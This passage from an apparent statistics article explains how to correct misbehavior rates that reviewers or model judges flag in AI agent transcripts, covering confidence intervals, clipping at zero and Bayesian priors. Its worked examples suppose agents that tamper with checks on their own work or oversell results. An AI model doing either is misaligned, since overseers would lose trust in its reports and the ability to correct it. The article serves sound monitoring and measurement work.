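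With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores ranked the models correctly in none of 100 attempts, and the corrected scores did so in 37. With GPT-4.1, which already ranked the models well, the correction reduced the number of correct rankings from 86 to 46 because the small calibration sets added more error through noise than the correction removed by reducing bias. When the researchers used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected scores gave 75 correct rankings and the raw scores gave 61. When the judge is good and the calibration set is small, ranking models by their raw scores can therefore be better.

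### Several kinds of misbehavior

Reviewers often sort transcripts into several categories, and they can mistake one kind of misbehavior for another. Suppose a team looks for overselling and for tampering, in which an agent weakens the checks on its own work, and no transcript contains both. (Transcripts with both would need their own category.) The table gives the probability of each label for each true category.

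| Reviewer's label | Tampering | Overselling | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Overselling | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Of 10,000 transcripts, 10 contain tampering, 200 contain overselling and 9,790 are clean. Reviewers will label about 116 as tampering, of which 8 contain tampering, 10 contain overselling and 98 are clean. They will label about 347 as overselling.

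Applying the ordinary formula to the tampering flags, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, gives about 20 cases, twice the true number. That specificity is right for clean transcripts, but reviewers wrongly report tampering in 5% of the transcripts that contain overselling.

The team would get the right estimate by using the average specificity for all transcripts without tampering, which is 98.92% for this mix. But if overselling later doubled to 400 cases, the tampering estimate would rise from 10 to about 20, even though the agents tampered no more than before.

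Estimating both rates together avoids this. Write t for the true rate of tampering and o for that of overselling, so that the clean share is 1 − t − o. The two apparent rates are:

tampering flags = 0.01 + 0.79t + 0.04o

overselling flags = 0.02 + 0.08t + 0.73o

The expected apparent rates are 1.159% and 3.468%. Subtracting the false flags expected if every transcript were clean leaves 0.159% and 1.468%. Solving the two equations then gives:

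t = (0.73 × 0.159% − 0.04 × 1.468%)/0.5735 = 0.1%

o = (0.79 × 1.468% − 0.08 × 0.159%)/0.5735 = 2%

The number 0.5735 is 0.79 × 0.73 − 0.04 × 0.08, and it takes the place of J.

With more than two categories, the correction is easier to write using a matrix. Let M be the table of probabilities, with a column for each true category and a row for each label. The apparent rates are M times the true rates, so multiplying the apparent rates by the inverse of M gives the true rates. Lee and colleagues show that with two categories this is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In that case, J is the determinant of M, which must be nonzero for M to have an inverse.

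The determinant is also zero if reviewers can't tell two kinds of misbehavior apart and so give both the same labels with the same probabilities. The team could merge the two kinds and estimate their combined rate, but not the rate of each.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that scores 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale and avoids extreme scores. Fifty papers deserved a strong reject, but the judge gave that score to 40 on average. The correction, which used 200 papers with known scores, raised this average to 54. For weak accepts, the true count was 250, and the correction lowered the judge's average from 312 to 265. The corrected counts varied more from run to run than the raw ones.

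Adding categories also greatly increases the number of error rates to estimate, from six for three categories to 420 for 21. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or, for ordered scores, assuming that the judge confuses only neighboring scores. The AI incident study by Lambros and Wilson would have been a hard case, with 21 categories including "out of scope". Because its base classifier never answered "out of scope", one row of the matrix would contain only zeros and the matrix would have no inverse, however many records the reviewer had checked.

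## Negative estimates, unstable estimates and confidence intervals

The correction gave back exactly the true rate in the running example because the sample contained the expected number of flags, 108. A real sample will usually contain somewhat more or fewer. Suppose reviewers flag only 95 of the 10,000 transcripts. The formula then gives:

(0.0095 + 0.99 − 1)/0.79 = −0.0006, or −0.06%

The arithmetic is correct, even though a true misbehavior rate cannot be negative. At a false-positive rate of 1%, we would expect 100 false flags from 10,000 clean transcripts. The reviewers raised only 95 flags in total, so subtracting the expected false flags leaves −5.

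If J is positive, the estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false-positive rate, 1 − Sp. The expected share is never below that rate, but the observed share often is, according to software documentation from the Bristol Vaccine Centre.

In the running example, the expected number of flags is 108, and the number typically varies by about ten from sample to sample. The estimate is negative when reviewers flag fewer than 100 transcripts, which will happen in about 21% of samples even if the team knows the reviewers' specificity exactly. If the system never misbehaved, about half of all samples would give a negative estimate. With a true rate of 0.1% and 100,000 transcripts instead of 10,000, fewer than 1% of samples would give a negative estimate.

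(The estimate can also exceed 100%, which happens when reviewers flag a larger share of transcripts than their sensitivity. This is only a concern for very common behaviors.)

Medical surveys have the same problem. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) mentions an Australian study of how common the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* was at different ages. The study reported only the apparent rates. If the researchers had corrected them for the blood test's errors, the estimates for two age groups would have been negative.

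Flor and colleagues also simulated about a million surveys, and 4% of the corrected estimates fell below zero or above 100%. They warn against applying that figure to real surveys. It would be far too low for rare misbehavior because their true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so only about one in a thousand was 0.1% or lower.

A negative estimate can also indicate that the assumed specificity is wrong for the traffic. Flor and colleagues suggest that when an estimate falls outside the possible range, it may be better not to correct it until someone has checked the test's error rates. That seems too strict for rare behaviors, where chance produces so many negative estimates. All the impossible values in their simulation were due to chance, because the error rates it used differed from the true rates only through sampling error. A team should first compare the estimate's distance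 below zero with its random error.

### Three sources of random error

The corrected rate depends on three proportions, and a team usually estimates all of them from samples. It gets p from n transcripts of traffic, Sp from m₀ clean calibration transcripts and Se from m₁ bad ones. Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the result. In the notation used here, it is:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/J²

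Each of the three terms starts from the ordinary variance of a proportion, such as p(1 − p)/n. The formula multiplies this by the square of how much the corrected rate moves when that proportion changes slightly:

- If p rises by a small amount, the corrected rate rises by 1/J times as much.
- If Sp rises, the corrected rate rises by (1 − π)/J times as much.
- If Se rises, the corrected rate falls by π/J times as much.

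For a rare behavior, 1 − π is almost 1 and π is almost 0. An error in the specificity therefore has nearly the same effect as an equal error in the apparent rate, while an error in the sensitivity has almost none.

Suppose the team in the running example tested its reviewers on 500 clean transcripts and 50 bad ones. The reviewers wrongly flagged 5 of the clean transcripts and caught 40 of the bad ones, so the estimated specificity is 0.99 and the estimated sensitivity is 0.80, which happen to be the true values. For each sample, the table gives the standard error (the typical size of the random error) that the corrected rate would have if the other two proportions were known.

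| Sample | Size | Flagged | Standard error (percentage points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 10,000 | 108 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Clean calibration transcripts | 500 | 5 | 0.56 | 95% |
| Bad calibration transcripts | 50 | 40 | 0.007 | 0.02% |
| All three together | | | 0.58 | 100% |

The standard error is almost six times the true rate of 0.10%. About 40% of such studies would produce a negative estimate, compared with 21% if the specificity were known.

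The table also shows that sensitivity has little effect on the estimate here. If the team wrongly used a sensitivity of 0.70 instead of 0.80, the estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

If the calibration set is a random sample of m transcripts from the traffic, about πm of them will be bad, and the sensitivity term becomes π·Se(1 − Se)/m, which is the form Chen and colleagues give. At a true rate of 0.1%, a team would need to label about 50,000 random transcripts to find 50 bad ones, so the bad transcripts usually have to come from a source other than random sampling.

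### One false flag more or fewer

The specificity estimate depends on only five false flags, and a different set of 500 clean transcripts could easily have produced four or six. With six, the estimated specificity is 494/500, or 0.988. The apparent rate is still 1.08%, and the corrected rate becomes:

(0.0108 + 0.988 − 1)/0.788 = −0.15%

With four false flags, the specificity is 0.992 and the corrected rate is 0.35%. A single label in the calibration set can therefore make the difference between an impossible estimate and one that is 3.5 times the true rate. Larger errors are not unusual. When the true specificity is 0.99, a set of 500 clean transcripts has at most two false flags about 12% of the time, which gives a corrected rate of at least 0.85%.

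A borderline transcript can have the same effect. If the people who assign the reference labels decide that one of the five false flags shows real misbehavior after all, the number of false flags falls to four.

Reviewing more traffic would barely reduce the total standard error. If the team reviewed a million transcripts instead of 10,000, the traffic sample would contribute a standard error of only 0.013 points, but the total would fall only from 0.58 to 0.56. Lee and colleagues make the same point more generally. Model judges are cheap enough to label enormous test sets, and as the test set grows, the width of the interval comes to depend only on the calibration set. The team would need about 9,300 clean calibration transcripts, all with reference labels, for them to contribute no more error than the original sample of 10,000.

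More traffic does help with measuring changes. If the team corrects every month's rate with the same calibration set, any error in the estimated specificity cancels when the team subtracts one month's rate from another's. As long as the reviewers' real error rates stay the same, the difference between two months of 10,000 transcripts has a standard error of about 0.19 points, all from sampling the traffic. But averaging twelve months of corrected rates would not remove the shared error, because it would make all twelve too high or all twelve too low.

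### Reviewers with a small J

Dividing the variance by J² divides the standard error by J. A J of 0.79 increases the standard error by about a quarter, and a J of 0.10 makes it ten times as large.

Some model judges are that weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two small language models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, the judge's estimated J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the judge may have done no better than chance. The interval for the corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

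Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With a separate calibration set for each model, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected difference ran from about −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

The variance formula is also unreliable when J is this small, because it assumes that small changes in the inputs produce proportional changes in the estimate. That assumption fails when the denominator could be close to zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J with its own interval and making a weaker claim if J is low. I think this is better than looking for a more sophisticated interval, because a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones provides little information to correct.

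### The Lang-Reiczigel interval

A guide from the Bristol Vaccine Centre lists three ways to account for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity: the Lang-Reiczigel interval, resampling, and a full Bayesian model, which gives a probability distribution for the true rate.

Lang and Reiczigel proposed their interval in 2014, in *Confidence limits for prevalence of disease adjusted for estimated sensitivity and specificity*, and Lee and colleagues adopt it for model judges. It uses the variance formula above but first adds a few imaginary transcripts to each sample, so that a sample with very few errors doesn't make the reviewers look perfect. For a 95% interval, where z = 1.96, the calculation for the running example goes as follows:

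1. Add one flagged and one passed transcript to each calibration group. Specificity changes from 495/500 to 496/502, or 98.80%. Sensitivity changes from 40/50 to 41/52, or 78.85%.
2. Add z²/2, or about 1.92, flagged transcripts to the traffic sample and the same number of passed ones. The apparent rate becomes 109.92/10,003.84, or 1.099%.
3. Apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the adjusted values. J is now 0.777, and the corrected rate is −0.12%.
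4. Shift this by 2z²·[π·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − π)·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀], using the adjusted values throughout. The shift is −0.02 percentage points, which puts the center of the interval at −0.15% after rounding.
5. Calculate the standard error from the variance formula with the adjusted values. It is 0.64 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.25 points on either side of the center.

The interval runs from −1.40% to 1.11%. Cutting off the impossible part leaves 0 to 1.11%.

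The interval's center is negative, although the plain estimate was 0.10%, because the first step added a sixth false flag to the five observed. The interval's width matters more, because the data are compatible both with a system that never misbehaves and with one that misbehaves in about 110 of 10,000 transcripts. The interval includes the raw rate of 1.08%, so the team can't rule out that the raw count was about right. If the team could review unlimited traffic and the flagged share stayed at 1.08%, the upper limit would fall only to 1.06%.

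A team that treated its specificity and sensitivity as exactly known would get a much narrower interval, from 0 to 0.36% after cutting off the negative part. Flor and colleagues tested four older methods, three of which make this assumption. The fourth, from Rogan and Gladen's own paper, allows for uncertain error rates but relies on a normal approximation that performs poorly. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. All four methods fell well short of that in the simulations, while the Lang-Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian interval came close. Flor and colleagues say the narrower intervals give "an impression of certainty that is unwarranted".

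Few of their simulated surveys involved a rare condition, so I checked the running example directly. I calculated how often each interval would contain the true rate of 0.1% if a team repeated the whole study many times, with new calibration transcripts each time. The interval that treats the error rates as known would contain it in only about a third of the studies, while the Lang-Reiczigel interval would contain it in about 96%.

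Cutting off the negative part of an interval can mislead when the whole interval lies below zero, as it would if reviewers had wrongly flagged 12 of the 500 clean calibration transcripts. Lee and colleagues' rule replaces any negative limit with zero, so the team would report an interval from 0 to 0, which looks like certainty that the system never misbehaves. A team that gets this result should report the limits before truncation and check its specificity estimate.

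### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the calculation on artificial samples drawn from the real ones. Fiedler uses it for corrected rates and resamples the calibration and test items separately. For the running example, one round has four steps:

1. Draw 500 transcripts at random from the 500 clean calibration transcripts, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Calculate the specificity.
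2. Draw 50 from the 50 bad calibration transcripts in the same way and calculate the sensitivity.
3. Draw 10,000 from the traffic sample and calculate the apparent rate.
4. Put the three results into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

After several thousand rounds, the team reports the range of the middle 95% of the corrected rates. Here that range is about −1.2% to 1.1%, and about 40% of the rounds give a negative rate. The upper limit is almost the same as that of the Lang-Reiczigel interval.

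The easiest mistake is to leave out the first two steps. A team that resampled only the traffic and kept the specificity at 0.99 in every round would get an interval of about −0.15% to 0.36% and miss the largest source of error.

The bootstrap can handle transcripts that aren't independent. The variance formula treats every transcript as a separate draw, but one heavy user can supply many similar ones. Fiedler's rule is to resample whatever unit the study's design is based on. If the team sampled users and then read all their sessions, it should resample users and keep each user's sessions together.

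The bootstrap interval includes no uncertainty about specificity when the calibration set contains no false alarms. Uber's detector raised none on 260 benign benchmark tasks, so every resample of those tasks would also have none and give a specificity of 100%. The Lang-Reiczigel method would instead use a specificity of 261/262, or 99.6%, which allows for some false alarms.

Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023) give a similar warning in a paper on estimating how common COVID-19 was early in the pandemic. They say that when a disease is rare and the test's error rates are uncertain, the conventional bootstrap and methods based on large-sample approximations may both be invalid. They propose intervals that are valid at any sample size. When a calibration set has only a few false flags, I would trust the bootstrap only if it roughly agrees with another method, as it does here.

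### Clipping at zero

Many teams replace a negative estimate with zero, which is called clipping or truncation. The reported rate is then at least possible. If a team must publish a single number and only wants it to be close to the truth, clipping can't make it less accurate, because the true rate is never below zero.

Clipped rates are too high on average, which causes problems when someone averages or compares them. If the specificity in the running example were known exactly, clipped estimates would average about 0.12% over many samples. With the specificity estimated from 500 clean transcripts, they would average about 0.29%, nearly three times the true rate, while unclipped estimates would average very close to 0.10%. Even a system that never misbehaved would have an average clipped rate of about 0.23%, so a developer who averaged the clipped rates of 20 such systems, each with its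 own calibration set, would report a substantial rate of misbehavior.

Clipping also hides evidence that the assumed specificity is wrong. Suppose reviewers have a specificity of 0.995 on real traffic, but the team uses 0.99 because its calibration transcripts were harder than average. At a true rate of 0.1%, reviewers would flag about 58 of 10,000 transcripts, and the corrected rate would be −0.53%. That is more than five standard errors below zero, based on the traffic sample alone, so sampling error in the traffic is unlikely to explain it. The assumed specificity must be too low, either because of sampling error in the calibration set or because its transcripts weren't like the traffic.

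If the team clips negative estimates to zero, it will report 0%, and will probably do so again the next month. The reported rate wouldn't usually rise above zero until the true rate passed about 0.63%, more than six times its starting level, so the monitoring system would miss the kind of increase it was meant to detect.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used a small calibration set to correct its model judge's rates, and clipped negative results to zero. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human-written and AI-written peer reviews of 82 scientific papers, and a model judge was used for some of the results. The judge had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative cases (3.2%), so the study used a specificity of 91/94 and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate was below 3.2%.

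That threshold is based on three errors in 94 cases. With one fewer error it would have been 2.1%, and with one more, 4.3%. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%. An apparent rate of 4% therefore gives a positive corrected estimate, but it would have become zero if the judge had made one more error. Apparent rates of 1% and 3% both become zero, although the difference between them might be real. This uncertainty matters little for apparent rates of 20% or 30%, which are far above the threshold. For apparent rates near 3%, a corrected rate of zero means only that the judge flagged no more cases than its estimated false-positive rate would explain.

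The online calculator run by Ausvet, an animal health consultancy, shows an estimate below zero as "<0", with a note that it is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. This avoids reporting an impossible rate as a measured zero, but it omits how far below zero the estimate was. A report on AI misbehavior can give the unclipped estimate and its interval, here 0.10% (−1.40% to 1.11%), and say that the true rate can't be negative. Readers can then average the estimate with other results or check the specificity.

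### When correction makes the estimate worse

The correction adds so much random error that it may leave a team further from the truth than the raw rate would. According to Fiedler's summary, Greiner's *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator* (2003) showed by an approximate calculation, and confirmed by simulation, that the corrected rate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one.

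Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias. The raw rate usually has a larger bias and a smaller variance than the corrected rate.

Lee and colleagues prove that the corrected rate has less bias than the raw rate once the calibration set has more than about 2q/(2q − 1)² items, assuming that the set has equal numbers of each class and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity both equal q. When q is 0.9, the threshold is three items. But the result concerns only bias, and three labels are too few for a useful correction.

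For the poor classifier in the example from Kloos and colleagues, correction does not reduce the error. The root mean squared error is 5.000 points for the raw share, all from bias, and 5.003 points for the corrected share, nearly all from random error. Four times as many labeled items would cut the corrected share's error to about 2.5 points, but the raw share would still be 5 points off however many items the classifier processed. Kloos and colleagues complain that some researchers mistake the raw share's low variance for high accuracy.

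In that example, the 1,000 labeled items were a random sample of the population, and just counting the positive ones gave a typical error of 1.6 points, much lower than with either method. The classifier was so inaccurate that its labels on the other 299,000 items weren't worth using with either method.

The table compares the typical error (root mean squared error) of the raw and corrected rates, using the running example's reviewers and the same sample sizes as before: 10,000 traffic transcripts, 500 clean calibration transcripts and 50 bad ones.

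| True rate | Typical error of raw rate (points) | Typical error of corrected rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 4.8% | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 0.95 |

When the true rate is 4.8%, missed cases and false flags cancel, so the raw rate has no bias and correcting it only adds noise. By my calculation, the raw rate has a smaller typical error than the corrected rate only when the true rate is between about 2% and 9%. The team doesn't know the true rate, but the Lang-Reiczigel interval for it, 0 to 1.11%, lies entirely below 2%. Correction is therefore the better choice here, even though the corrected rate is very uncertain.

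For rare behaviors there is a simple rule of thumb. The raw rate is too high by about 1 − Sp. If the traffic sample is large, the corrected rate's standard error is about √((1 − Sp)/m₀)/J. The second is smaller than the first when:

m₀(1 − Sp) > 1/J²

The left side is the expected number of false flags in the calibration set. For the reviewers in the running example, 1/J² is 1.6, so correction improves the estimate on average if the calibration set is large enough to produce about two false flags. When the calculation also includes the error from the traffic sample, the break-even point is about 170 clean transcripts.

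With only 100 clean transcripts, the corrected rate has a typical error of 1.27 percentage points, larger than the raw rate's 0.98. Such a set also has a 37% chance of containing no false flags. The team would then estimate the specificity as 100%, and the formula would adjust only for missed cases. This would raise the estimate from 1.08% to 1.35%, even though the true rate is 0.1%.

Correction also matters for the confidence interval, not only for mean squared error. In the running example, the usual 95% interval around the raw rate runs from 0.88% to 1.28%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. Reviewing more traffic would narrow it further while keeping it centered near 1.08%. The Lang-Reiczigel interval is much wider but contains the true rate, and its width shows that 500 clean calibration transcripts are too few to measure a behavior this rare. The corrected interval is therefore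 worth calculating and publishing alongside the raw count, even when the calibration set is too small for the corrected rate to be a good single estimate.

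## Bayesian versions of the correction

The Rogan-Gladen formula takes single values for the apparent rate, sensitivity and specificity, and a team has to calculate the uncertainty of the result separately. A Bayesian version puts π, Se and Sp into one model and gives each combination of their values a probability based on how well that combination fits all the counts.

### The model

The team has three counts, and the model describes each as a binomial draw, which is the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries:

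- flags in n traffic transcripts: y ~ Binomial(n, Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π))
- false flags among m₀ known clean transcripts: x₀ ~ Binomial(m₀, 1 − Sp)
- catches among m₁ known bad transcripts: x₁ ~ Binomial(m₁, Se)

In the running example the counts are 108 of 10,000, 5 of 500 and 40 of 50.

The model also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the values of π, Se and Sp before anyone sees the counts. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, start with a flat prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and describe it as a placeholder for whatever else is known.

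By Bayes' rule, the probability of a combination given the counts (its posterior probability) is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the three counts under it. The calculation has four steps:

1. List possible combinations of π, Se and Sp, with a prior probability for each.
2. For each combination, calculate the binomial probability of each count and multiply the results by the prior.
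3. Divide every product by the sum of all the products, so that they add up to 100%.
4. For each value of π, add up the probabilities of all the combinations that contain it.

### A small grid

Sensitivity has little effect in the running example, so it stays at 0.80 while π and the false-positive rate each take five values. The 25 combinations have equal prior probability. The table gives the expected number of flags in 10,000 transcripts for each combination. The second column gives the probability of exactly 5 false flags in 500 clean transcripts at each false-positive rate.

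| False-positive rate | Chance of 5 in 500 | π = 0 | π = 0.25% | π = 0.5% | π = 0.75% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.6% | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| 0.6% | 10.1% | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 139 |
| 0.8% | 15.7% | 80 | 100 | 120 | 139 | 159 |
| 1.0% | 17.6% | 100 | 120 | 140 | 159 | 179 |
| 1.2% | 16.1% | 120 | 140 | 159 | 179 | 199 |

Take a true rate of 0.25% and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The apparent rate would be 0.80 × 0.0025 + 0.008 × 0.9975, or 0.998%. The binomial function in any spreadsheet gives a 2.77% chance of exactly 108 flags at that rate. Multiplying by 15.7% gives 0.00434. The products for all 25 combinations add up to 0.0270, so this combination has a posterior probability of 16.1%. The full results, in percent, are:

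| False-positive rate | π = 0 | π = 0.25% | π = 0.5% | π = 0.75% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.6% | 0 | 0.2 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.8% | 0.3 | 16.1 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0% | 18.4 | 13.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2% | 12.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (before rounding) | 30.9 | 30.5 | 23.3 | 12.2 | 3.1 |

The average of π, weighted by the bottom row, is 0.32%, but five values are too few for an accurate answer. With a very fine grid, and with sensitivity allowed to vary too, the posterior mean is about 0.40%, and the shortest 95% credible interval (a range that holds 95% of the probability) is 0 to about 0.9%.

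A grid becomes impractical when the model has many unknowns. With ten reviewers, the grid would need 21 dimensions, two for each reviewer's error rates and one for the misbehavior rate. Programs such as Stan and JAGS instead draw random combinations of values in proportion to their posterior probability, and the team summarizes the draws.

Because the model gives no probability to negative values of π, the estimate cannot be negative. The sample with 95 flags, for which the Rogan-Gladen estimate was −0.06%, has a posterior mean of about 0.33% and an interval from 0 to about 0.8%. The interval also accounts for uncertainty about the reviewers' error rates without a separate formula, because step 4 sums over all their possible values.

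The choice of interval matters when the misbehavior rate is near zero. A central 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end, so its lower limit is always above zero, even for a system that never misbehaves. In the running example, it would extend from about 0.02% to 1.0%, which a reader could take as proof of some misbehavior. Gelman and Carpenter use the shortest interval for this reason.

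### What traffic alone cannot determine

Four combinations in the first table would produce about 100 flags. They lie on a diagonal, from a true misbehavior rate of zero with a false-positive rate of 1% to a true rate of 0.75% with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The traffic count is almost equally probable under these two extremes, at 2.8% and 2.7%. Only the calibration count distinguishes between them, because five false flags in 500 are about five times as likely at a false-positive rate of 1% as at 0.4%.

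More traffic would not show which point on the diagonal is right. It measures the combination Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π), so it would only locate the diagonal itself more precisely. Suppose a team had unlimited traffic, a flagged share of exactly 1.08%, a known sensitivity of 0.80 and no clean calibration transcripts. Any false-positive rate from 0 to 1.08% would fit the data perfectly, with the corresponding true rate falling from 1.35% to 0. Statisticians say that the traffic data do not identify π. A Bayesian program will still print an estimate, but the priors alone will determine its position along the diagonal.

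*Catching One in Five* gives the example of a model judge that catches only about a fifth of defects. If the judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its exact sensitivity and on its specificity, which the study had to assume. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, and the paper argues that this cannot bound the true rate without human labels. That is right if the judge's sensitivity could be close to zero. If human labels had shown that the sensitivity was at least 0.20, zero flags in 10,000 transcripts would put the true rate below about 0.15%.

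### Priors on the reviewers' error rates

The usual prior for a proportion is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters can be read as counts of imaginary observations. Starting from a flat prior, Flor and colleagues turn a validation study with x correct results out of m into a Beta(x + 1, m − x + 1) distribution. In the running example, 495 correct passes and 5 false flags give Beta(496, 6) for the specificity. The team gets the same result whether it enters the calibration counts as data, as above, or uses this Beta distribution as its prior for Sp.

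Expert opinion can enter in the same form, and its strength can be measured in transcripts. A Beta(a, b) prior with mean 0.99 has a standard deviation of √(0.99 × 0.01/(a + b + 1)). If an expert believes the specificity is 99%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, a + b must be about 9,900. This is equivalent to having checked reviewers on 9,900 clean transcripts. Few people could justify that much confidence, and assuming the specificity is exactly 0.99 requires even more.

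Some researchers leave out the two added 1s. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) uses Beta(true negatives, false positives) for specificity. A COVID-19 antibody test had given 3 false positives on 800 blood samples from before the pandemic, so the distribution was Beta(797, 3). The choice matters when there are few false flags. For the running example, Beta(495, 5) has an average false-positive rate of 1.0%, while Beta(496, 6) has one of 1.2%, a difference twice the true misbehavior rate. With no false flags, leaving out the 1s gives Beta(true negatives, 0), which isn't a valid distribution.

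The traffic data also change the estimates of the reviewers' error rates. In the running example, adding the traffic count lowers the average false-positive rate from 1.2% to about 0.8%. The true misbehavior rate cannot be negative, so the model rules out false-positive rates much higher than the flagged share of 1.08%.

### Priors on the true rate

A flat prior on π gives a 1% chance to a misbehavior rate below 1% and a 50% chance to a rate above 50%. Those probabilities are implausible for a deployed AI system, so the prior is less neutral than it sounds. The table shows the running example under this prior and two others that put most of their probability near zero.

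| Prior on π | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Shortest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.40% | 0 to 0.9% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.33% | 0 to 0.8% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0 to 0.29% |

The last row matches the true rate of 0.1%, but only because the prior already had that mean. The prior's 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.30%, and the review of 10,000 transcripts and the 550 calibration labels hardly changed it. A team with a prior mean of 0.05% would have got an estimate of about 0.05%.

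Changing the prior mean from 50% to 1% has much less effect. The data already rule out rates of several percent, so their prior probability matters little. The shape of the prior between 0 and about 1% matters more, because the data can't distinguish between rates in that range.

The posterior mean under the flat prior is four times the true rate, although the most probable value of π is still about 0.1%. The data are weak enough to fit a wide range of values, and because π cannot be negative, that range extends much further above 0.1% than below it, which raises the mean. Even a system that never misbehaves would typically produce about 100 flags and a posterior mean of about 0.35%. Averaging the posterior means of many such systems would overstate their misbehavior, for the same reason that averaging clipped estimates does.

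Kuh and colleagues found the same upward bias in simulations without any test errors. When samples were small and the condition was rare, a Bayesian model with a vague prior tended to overestimate the prevalence. The maximum likelihood estimate, which is the value that makes the data most probable, tended to be too low. Both biases disappeared in larger samples.

Priors can also affect the estimate through parts of the model that seem unrelated to the reviewers. Kuh and colleagues investigated a survey of Melbourne blood donors in which 77 of 4,799 samples tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. Oddly, the estimated prevalence fell further each time the analysts adjusted for another characteristic, such as postcode or age group. The adjustment for differences between donors and residents did not explain this, because the model's prediction for the sample itself fell in the same way.

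They traced the fall to feedback between two parts of the model. Each new characteristic had its own vague priors, which together changed the model's prior on overall prevalence. That changed the estimated specificity, which lowered the estimated prevalence. A team that adjusts for user type, language and product in the same model as reviewer error could run into the same problem. A specificity estimate that changes when the team adds a variable describing the traffic would be one warning sign.

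### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The best-known dispute over these choices began in April 2020, when Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for COVID-19 antibodies. Fifty people (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to resemble the county, they estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected, a much smaller share than the 0.5% to 1% that others had estimated elsewhere.

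The test had given negative results for 399 of 401 samples known to be negative, and positive results for 103 of 122 known to be positive. These values give a Rogan-Gladen estimate of 1.2%. But two false positives in 401 samples provide very little evidence about the false-positive rate. If the real rate had been 1.5%, enough to produce all 50 positives with nobody infected, a validation study of that size would still have found two or fewer false positives about 6% of the time.

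Gelman and Carpenter fitted the model described above with flat priors and got a 95% interval for the infection rate of 0 to 1.8%. They concluded that the data gave no strong evidence of a substantial infection rate, though they didn't think the true rate was zero, since there were known cases. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) ran the same model again in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* and got an interval of 0.09% to 1.8%. The lower limit of a shortest interval can easily move this much between runs when the probability density is nearly flat near zero.

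Bendavid and colleagues then revised their paper with more validation data, from 13 studies of the test's specificity and 3 of its sensitivity. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, their new estimates were 1.2% (0.7% to 1.8%) without weighting and 2.8% (1.3% to 4.7%) with it. They had pooled the specificity studies, which gave 3,308 correct results out of 3,324. Pooling is valid only if the test had the same specificity in every study, and the counts suggest it did not. One study found no false positives in 1,102 samples, while another found 4 in 150.

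In a blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), Gelman gave an interval of 0.3% to 2.4% for the infection rate, compared with the researchers' 0.7% to 1.8%. Most of the extra width came from allowing the test's error rates to vary between laboratories.

Gelman and Carpenter's paper does this with a hierarchical model, in which each study j has its own specificity, drawn from a common distribution:

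logit(Sp_j) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The logit, or log odds, is log(Sp/(1 − Sp)). It maps values between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded scale, so a normal distribution can't produce a specificity above 100%. The mean μ describes a typical study, and σ describes how much the studies differ. If σ is zero, all the studies have the same specificity, and pooling their counts is correct. If σ is very large, the other studies provide almost no information about the one in Santa Clara. Sensitivity has its own μ and σ.

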